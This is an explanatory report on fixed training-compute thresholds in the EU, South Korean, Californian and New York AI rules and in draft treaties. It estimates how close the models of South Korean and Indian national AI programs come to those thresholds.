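# National AI programs of middle powers and fixed training-compute thresholds

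## How training compute is measured and which rules set thresholds by it

A national AI program, often called sovereign AI by officials and journalists, is a government-funded or government-backed effort to build AI computing capacity or AI models at home. Many of the countries with such programs are middle powers, which have money and engineers to put into AI but far less computing capacity than the United States or China. They include South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France and Switzerland. Legislators in Europe, South Korea and the United States have written rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would do the same worldwide. Whether those rules apply to the national programs depends on how large the programs' models are, how quickly computation gets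 cheaper, and how computation is counted under each rule.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of national AI programs. As of June 2026, its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 185 projects. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit tie to national strategy and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Governments give different reasons for funding these projects. Some want to protect sensitive data and secure capable systems for defense and intelligence. Others expect investment and jobs, want models that handle their own languages well, or worry about depending on American or Chinese suppliers. According to CNAS, 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China.

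Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. The laws discussed below impose duties on the training of models, so a new data center triggers none of them until someone trains a large model there. Most of the model projects are modest in scale and train an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) a little further on local text. CNAS counted only 21 projects that train their own models from scratch, though that is more than double the number at the end of 2024. Few of the programs are independent of American industry. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, so American export rules can affect a program well before it has trained anything.

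### Why regulators count computation

An AI model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step as the model processes its data. The arithmetic for this is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A fixed threshold is an absolute amount of training compute, set in a rule, above which duties apply.

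Heim and Koessler (2024) give one of the fullest defenses of such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue mainly that compute roughly tracks what a model can do. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm. Since none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter to identify models that officials should examine. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need.

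The other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires an existing model. Training cost also rises with compute. Assuming an optimistic 2024 rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares small developers. That protection weakens as chips get cheaper, because developers with smaller budgets can then reach the threshold. National programs are a good example of such developers.

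Heim and Koessler were partly answering a 2024 paper by Hooker, which questioned whether compute indicates risk at all and warned that thresholds would soon be obsolete. Later work on training data gives that doubt some support. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI team, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on carefully selected text with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That model outperformed another company's 1.2-billion-parameter model, which was above the threshold at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as much compute. The comparison covers a handful of multiple-choice tests, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in showing that data selection improves models.

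The harm from wrongly catching a model depends on what happens when it crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to notify an agency, the mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. A treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute has no later stage at which to correct the mistake, so it depends much more on compute being an accurate proxy.

Developers can also stay under a threshold and still end up with a very capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation for inference, when the finished model answers questions. It found no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference compute. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that outsiders, such as companies that rent out chips, could verify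 a developer's training-compute figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up no independent technical means of doing so and relied on self-reported numbers.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers who need to estimate training compute for the EU can use either of two methods from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Outside analysts use the same two methods when a developer doesn't publish a total.

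The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers count training text. The factor of 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. As the token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

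That calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Many recent large models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the formula gives a good estimate for these models when it uses the number of active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters in total and 35 billion active, trained on the same 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the compute of the dense model, even though this model has ten times as many parameters. Using the total of 700 billion would give 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the correct figure, and would wrongly place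 the model over the EU's upper threshold of 10^25.

Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to the training compute of dense models, because compute depends equally on the amount of training text. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

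The hardware-based method ignores the design of the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform each second, in FLOP/s. Utilization is the share of that peak the training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, a training run might use 1,000 chips for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

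The number of chips, the length of the run and the chips' peak speed are often public, but utilization seldom is, so outsiders usually have to guess it. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, while *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) uses a range of 30 to 50 percent to work out costs. For the 1,000-chip run above, that range gives 2.6 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate also depends on numerical precision. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in the coarser 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now train with. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so an estimate has to use the peak speed for the precision used in training and a utilization figure measured against that peak.

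Suppose a developer reports that a model has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, using 1,000 such chips for 100 days. The architecture method gives 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hardware method, assuming 40 percent utilization, gives 3.5 × 10^24. The developer's report could still be accurate. The chips may have run at 24 percent, which would make the two estimates agree. Or they may have run at 40 percent but spent some of the 100 days repeating work after crashes, or on later stages of training that the 10 trillion tokens leave out. The hardware estimate includes all the work the chips did in that period, while the architecture estimate covers only one uninterrupted pass through the stated text. The architecture estimate also omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in a long document, which is usually a small addition.

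### What goes into the count

A rule therefore has to specify both a number and which computation counts toward it, and people disagree about whether to include work done after the main training run. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first run on general text. They argued that developers repeat fine-tuning many times and that it usually added about 1 percent to the total. The most they knew of for a large model was 14 percent. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. This shift weakens the argument that later stages are too small to matter.

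California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also uses a cumulative total for its upper threshold. The European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Developers who build on an existing model's parameters have to add the compute that went into those parameters. For models below the upper threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributed to changing the parameters.

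The formula with the factor of 6 leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. A model with 35 billion active parameters therefore uses 7 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1 trillion tokens, about 3% of the 2.1 × 10^24 in the mixture-of-experts example. But the Commission also counts the compute used to generate discarded text, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer who keeps one sample in ten must generate 10 trillion tokens to obtain 1 trillion, which takes 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a third as much as the main run.

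For the EU count, developers need not include safety tests, exploratory research, or failed experiments whose results they discard. They can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller one learns to imitate, and the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The list of exclusions does not mention the compute used to run a reward model after it is trained. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for sovereign AI, gives one developer's interpretation, which includes this compute. For each stage of reinforcement learning, it adds a separate block of 32 Nvidia B200 chips used only to run the language model that graded the answers.

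The Commission allows the reported figure to be off by 30 percent either way. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount could be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25. The uncertainty is larger when a developer publishes no total. By April 2024, the research group Epoch AI had found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. In a study for the group, Rahman, Owen and You listed another 86 that might have been above it, but they lacked the details to confirm it.

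### The thresholds

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds to classify models under its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines and helps identify general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. This threshold is only indicative, so a model above it that can do nothing except transcribe speech does not qualify. The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk and so fall under its heaviest duties, but developers can contest the presumption, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

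The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that amount, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, according to Heim and Koessler. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but other governments still use the 10^26 threshold. South Korea adopted it, and so did California, whose law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act at first also included a compute-cost threshold of $100 million, which the final version dropped to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

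Thresholds in proposed treaties vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. The four that give numbers would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upward.

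| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | 10^23 | Indicative criterion in Commission guidelines; duties apply since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | 10^25 | In force; duties apply since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force since January 22, 2026 |
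| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Repealed January 2025 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 prohibited; 10^22 monitored | Proposal |

The New York dates are from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice by the law firm Wiley.

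Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase in compute. The 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, at 40 percent utilization, would pass 10^23 FLOP in about three days, 10^24 in a month, 10^25 in more than nine months and 10^26 in nearly eight years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is ten times the EU's lower threshold but one hundredth of the South Korean and American ones.

The training compute of the largest models has risen a long way relative to these thresholds. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler described models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as frontier models. On November 30, 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 as about 100 times below the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at roughly 10^27. A threshold defined relative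 to the largest model trained so far would have risen with them. The EU comes closest to this approach. Its Act describes systemic-risk models as ones that match or exceed the most advanced, and the Commission has to adjust the 10^25 figure when technical developments make it necessary. As long as a threshold stays fixed, a country can cross it while remaining well behind the frontier.

News reports and legal summaries can also confuse the units. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a speed, just as liters measure an amount of water and liters per second measure its flow. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which makes the two easy to mix up. A summary of the EU guidelines by the news site PYMNTS gave a model's training compute as 10^24 "floating-point operations per second". Taken literally, that speed would require a billion chips of the kind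 in the example. Some rules and proposals do use speed, however. The 2023 executive order had a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain speed, and two of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters starting at 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. The 1,000-chip cluster has a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s, so it would reach the higher of those two limits even before it trained a model.

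## South Korea: models near 2 × 10^24 FLOP and a larger program planned for 2027

South Korea runs its national AI program as an elimination contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams for its Independent AI Foundation Model Project (companies usually translate the name as the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project). The teams were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, later admitted Motif Technologies as a replacement, and eliminated it in August 2026. That leaves LG AI Research, the mobile phone operator SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The ministry is due to name two finalists in February 2027.

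The teams develop their own models instead of adapting foreign ones, and they release the parameters along with technical reports. This makes their training compute easier to estimate than that of most national programs. Total parameter count gets the most attention, however. LG AI Research announced K-EXAONE 2.0 on July 31, 2026, calling it the largest foundation model developed in Korea, at 750 billion parameters. All the models discussed below use a mixture-of-experts design, so their total parameter counts are a poor guide to how close they are to a compute threshold.

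### A.X K1 and its published budget

SK Telecom designed its first model for the project around a fixed amount of compute and published the calculation. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) starts from the number of Nvidia H200 chips available, the days in the schedule and the speed the company expected from each chip:

1,024 chips × 75 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP

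The speed in this plan came from another developer's published results. SK Telecom's own H200 chips were slower, although an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. In the company's first configuration, each chip reached only 9.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the 16-bit peak, because the chips spent so much time exchanging data over the network. Dividing the model among the chips differently raised this to 2.6 × 10^14. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and merging some calculations raised it to 3.0 × 10^14, still about a fifth below the planned speed.

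SK Telecom expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips after several days to keep to its planned total compute. Pre-training took about 73 days. If all 1,536 chips had run at the best measured speed throughout, the total would have been about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The real figure must be lower, since the run began on fewer chips and the best speed came from a test on 64 machines.

The architecture method gives a lower number. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and its three listed training stages used 7 trillion, 1.66 trillion and 0.6 trillion tokens, or 9.26 trillion altogether:

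6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (9.26 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

SK Telecom also gives a rounded total of 10 trillion tokens, which would imply 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimate of 1.8 × 10^24 is right, the chips averaged about 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the 73 days, or 63 percent of their best measured speed. That is plausible, given crashes and slower training on long documents. The chips also recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and the factor of 6 does not count that arithmetic. A.X K1 probably took between 1.8 and 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

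An estimate based only on the hardware could have been far too high. Multiplying the 8-bit peak of 1,536 chips by 73 days and the European Commission's 50 percent utilization figure gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the architecture estimate and just below the EU's upper threshold. Hardware-based estimates may be especially likely to overstate the compute used by national programs, because their engineers are often running a cluster of this size for the first time and achieve lower utilization than the largest American laboratories would.

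### A.X K2: more parameters for about the same compute

SK Telecom's second model is a third larger by total parameters, at 688 billion. Nearly all of the increase comes from additional experts. Each layer of the new model has 256 experts to choose from, up from 192, but a token still passes through only eight of them plus one that every token uses. The number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), pre-training used about 8.2 trillion tokens, fewer than before, so the estimate goes down:

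6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (8.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Using total parameters by mistake would give 3.4 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's upper threshold.

Compute did not grow, because SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on a cluster with a lower peak speed and used it for slightly less time. The cluster had 512 B200 chips, a newer Nvidia model, and the company used it for about 70 days. A B200 can do about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's combined peak was 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a quarter less than the 3.1 × 10^18 of the 1,536 older chips. Even at 50 percent utilization, 70 days on the newer cluster would have yielded 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate of 1.6 × 10^24 implies utilization of about 12 percent.

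To save memory, SK Telecom discarded each layer's intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass, which amounts to running the forward pass twice. Counting this extra work raises the estimate to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, brought the total to about 8.5 trillion tokens and adds roughly 4 percent to the compute. Even with both additions, the estimate is well below 10^25 FLOP.

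The company had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens but trained the model on only half of them, because it lacked the chips and time to use more. Training on the full collection would have taken about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A larger cluster would therefore increase training compute fairly directly, at least up to that amount.

A.X K2 nonetheless performs much better than A.X K1. SK Telecom reports on the model's Hugging Face card that the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 8.3 to 27.8 percent, and the score on a test of reasoning over long documents rose from 26 to 66 percent. The model also earned 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, using a procedure that repeatedly refines its proofs and so requires extra computation at inference.

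This weakens the case that training compute tracks ability. The comparison is unusually clean, since the developer and the number of active parameters stayed the same while estimated compute fell slightly. But part of the improvement came from other developers' compute. SK Telecom generated new training text with stronger open-weight models, and the compute used to train those models is not included in the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Fixed thresholds may miss this kind of progress for some time, since a national program can keep training on text from better models without using more compute in its own runs.

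### Solar Open 2 and Motif 3

Upstage's first model for the project had 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives its training text as 20 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The successor has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists training stages of 10 trillion, 1 trillion and 0.865 trillion tokens, which imply about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The successor's estimated compute is about a quarter lower than the first model's, although it has about two and a half times as many total parameters.

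Upstage cut its pool of text from 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion by selecting it more carefully. It also changed the architecture. In a test with models of 10 billion parameters, the new design reached a set score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, after 210 billion tokens, while the old design needed 671 billion. The saving was smaller on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the new design needed 210 billion tokens and the old one 377 billion. Savings measured on small models do not always carry over to large ones, but these suggest how a developer can build a more capable model without approaching a compute threshold.

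Solar Open 2's compute total depends on how much of the first model's training compute is counted. Upstage started Solar Open 2 with 5.69 billion parameters copied from the first model, about 2.3 percent of the new model's parameters, and trained the rest from random values. Leaving out the first model's compute keeps the total at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the compute used to train the copied parameters, almost all of which were active for every token, adds about 6 × (5.69 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 1.8 × 10^24. Adding the whole first run gives 2.5 × 10^24.

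The copied parameters may have made little difference by the end of training. When Upstage tested a 200-billion-parameter version, the model needed 12.6 billion tokens to reach a given level of error with the copied parameters and 21.5 billion without them. That saving of about 9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the full training text, although the advantage was still growing at that point. If the effect did stay small, adding the whole first run to Solar Open 2's total would count a great deal of computation that did little for the model.

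Generating synthetic text could add to the total compute. Upstage's main recipe is 60 percent synthetic, or about 6 trillion tokens. Generating all the synthetic text with a model that has 35 billion active parameters would have taken another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, before counting discarded drafts. I assumed that model's size, so the estimates below leave this compute out.

Motif 3 used the least training compute of the second-stage models. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports 314 billion total parameters, 13.2 billion of them active, and about 12.5 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. That figure excludes post-training, and another 130 billion tokens of training would put the model over the threshold.

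In that later work, Motif Technologies made seven specialist copies of the model, for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, and then trained the final model to imitate all of them. Upstage did the same with twelve. Including the compute used to train the specialists would give a higher total than counting only the final model's training. For Motif 3, the counting method could determine whether the total is above or below 10^24 FLOP.

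Motif 3's training text involves less uncertainty. About 70 percent of it came from a public collection released by Nvidia, so the EU's count excludes the compute used to generate the collection's synthetic text. The number of tokens, however, depends on how a developer divides text. Motif Technologies treats some common phrases as single tokens and estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' methods. The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, which is 12.5 trillion. A model of the same size with a less compact method would have needed at least a fifth more compute to process the same text.

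### K-EXAONE 2.0 and the compute it inherited

LG AI Research made its second model by upcycling, which means enlarging a trained model and training it further. The first K-EXAONE had 236 billion parameters, with 23 billion active. According to LG's model card on Hugging Face, the developers made the network deeper and wider, bringing it to 750 billion parameters, with 37 billion active. They then put it through further general pre-training, a stage focused on difficult material, and post-training.

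The compute in K-EXAONE 2.0 therefore includes both the compute used to train LG's first model and the compute added since. Training the first model took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. If LG used between 8.2 trillion and 20 trillion tokens, the range of the SK Telecom and Upstage models, that training took between 1.1 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken 72 trillion tokens, far above that range.

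The new training took 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, more than before because the model has more active parameters. LG's model card doesn't give a token count, but 10 trillion new tokens, for example, would add 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to between 3.3 and 5.0 × 10^24. To pass 10^25 with the inherited compute included, LG would have needed to train on 32 to 40 trillion new tokens in the seven months between the two models, which I think is very unlikely for a project of this size. K-EXAONE 2.0 may still have more training compute than any other model in the contest, but only if the law counts inherited compute, because its new compute alone might be no larger than A.X K1's.

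The extra training helped unevenly. LG AI Research reports an average of 70.1 over 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3, with most of the large gains in programming and long documents. The model's score rose from 49.4 to 68.2 percent on a test of fixing real software faults but slipped from 83.8 to 83.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge exam. SK Telecom appears to have gained more from better data at constant compute than LG did from tripling its model's size, although the two companies used different tests.

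The last two columns of the table show the factor by which each model's training compute would have to grow to reach the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Where a figure is listed as "not found," the company may still have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Parameters: total / active (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Published compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
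|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 519 / 33 | 9.26 | 2.55 × 10^24 (planned) | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 (planned), 5.5 (estimated) | 39, 55 |
| A.X K2 | 688 / 33 | 8.2 | Not found | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.2 | 62 |
| Solar Open | 102 / 12 | 20 | Not found | 1.4 × 10^24 | 6.9 | 69 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 / 15 | 11.9 | Not found | New: 1.1 × 10^24; inherited: 0 to 1.4 × 10^24 | 4.0 to 9.4 | 40 to 94 |
| K-EXAONE | 236 / 23 | Not found; 8.2 to 20 assumed | Not found | 1.1 to 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 to 8.8 | 36 to 88 |
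| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 / 37 | New: not found; 10 assumed | Not found | Inherited: 1.1 to 2.8 × 10^24; new: 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 20 to 30 |
| Motif 3 | 314 / 13.2 | 12.5 | Not found | 9.9 × 10^23 | 10 | 101 |

All seven are far above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and no reasonable change to the assumptions would alter that. They are only a factor of four or five below 10^25 FLOP, a gap that a longer run on a larger cluster could close. The government is planning roughly that kind of run.

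### The third stage and the 2027 program

The government has promised about 1,000 B200 chips for the third stage, probably for each team rather than for all three combined. This reading is inferred from the second stage, and the allocation has not been confirmed. If the three teams shared 1,000 chips equally, each would have about 333, a third fewer than the 512 that SK Telecom used for A.X K2, with about half the peak speed of the cluster that trained A.X K1. Shrinking the clusters as the contest nears its final choice would be strange.

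On that reading, each team would have nearly twice the supply SK Telecom had, and a 70-day run at the speed of the A.X K2 run would use about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is almost exactly what SK Telecom would have needed to train A.X K2 on all the text it had collected. If the three teams have to share the supply, the same run would provide only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for each team, and the next models could well use less compute than the current ones.

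The government also plans a much larger, separate program to build a frontier model, due in March 2027 with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (a little over $3 billion). Money would then no longer be the main obstacle to South Korea reaching the thresholds. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP is a small part of that budget, even after allowing for staff, data and failed experiments. Getting enough chips into one cluster and running them at a reasonable speed may prove harder, as SK Telecom's experience with 1,024 H200s suggests.

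The plan has raised doubts about running both programs. The current contest is due to produce its two finalists in February 2027, one month before the larger program starts. Both programs need the same Nvidia chips and engineers who have trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Most of those engineers in South Korea probably work for the teams already competing. If the finalists move to the frontier program, their winning models may get little further work. If other teams run it, the finalists could be competing for staff with a better-funded project backed by the same government.

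## India: subsidized shared chips and models trained from scratch

India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, has many more chips than South Korea's and shares them among hundreds of projects, while South Korea gives a large cluster to each of a few competing teams. The Indian government launched the mission in 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), a figure from its *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The budget pays for more than chips. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, 19 percent goes to a center that develops models and 18.7 percent to financing start-ups.

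### How developers get chips

The government rents the chips instead of buying them. Private data-center companies bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, and developers apply for them through an online portal. The suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU per hour, and about ₹140 for an Nvidia H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

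The government usually pays 40 percent of the bill, which would bring the average price down to ₹69, close to the ₹65 (well under one US dollar) that officials quote. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* explains that start-ups building foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) can get the full cost covered.

*IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports the latest exact count, 38,231 GPUs, which a minister gave to parliament in March 2026. The count was about 34,000 in May 2025, according to *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from PIB, the government's press office. These totals can include chips that nobody can use yet. In June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over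 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission announced plans for another 20,000, and a bidding round for 10,000 was under way in October.

Most users are small. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) lists 190 projects approved by March 2026, including 78 from government bodies, 46 from start-ups and small businesses and 27 from researchers or universities. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts the total at 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. That averages about 39,000 hours per project. A project that used all those hours for one training run on H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over half of the EU's lower threshold.

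Developers of foundation models go through a separate competition and can receive thousands of chips each. The government chose 12 developers from more than 500 proposals in the first two phases, according to PIB, and had selected 20 proposals by August 2026. The two largest known allocations went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a nonprofit consortium led by the engineering university IIT Bombay.

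Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The published project cost of ₹246.71 crore supports this, since it works out to ₹137 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the H100 price. In September 2025 the ministry approved 13,642 Nvidia GPUs for BharatGen for 12 months, more than three times as many as Sarvam received, as Das reported in Mint.

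The 9.3 million GPU-hours can't include these allocations in full, because Sarvam's alone comes to about 18 million. The total may cover only the ordinary projects, or only the hours released so far.

### The Sarvam and BharatGen models

Sarvam trained its two main models from scratch, entirely in India and on the Mission's chips. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives 2.4 billion active parameters and 16 trillion tokens for the smaller one:

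6 × (2.4 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger model has 10.3 billion active parameters, according to the model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, and trained on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.03 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

These figures exclude the compute Sarvam used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training text, and Sarvam has not quantified either. Sarvam has since updated the larger model's parameters, but its documentation still lists 12 trillion pre-training tokens, so the update probably involved only later stages of training.

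The company's previous model, Sarvam-M, was adapted from Mistral Small, made by the French company Mistral AI. Under the EU's cumulative count, its total would have to include the compute that Mistral used. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) scored Sarvam-M at 8 on its index of general ability and the models trained from scratch higher, with 12 for the 30-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam also reports that its largest model scored 11.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. SK Telecom's A.X K1 scored 8.3 percent with more than twice the estimated compute, although each company ran its own tests, possibly under different conditions.

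In July 2026 Sarvam announced two more models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). If the larger one is a dense model trained from scratch, its training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be slightly more than the 105-billion-parameter model took, even though the new model has a third fewer parameters and was trained on a sixth as much text.

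BharatGen's models are smaller. Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi, according to Business Today (2025). If it is a dense model, as models of that size usually are, its training took 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold.

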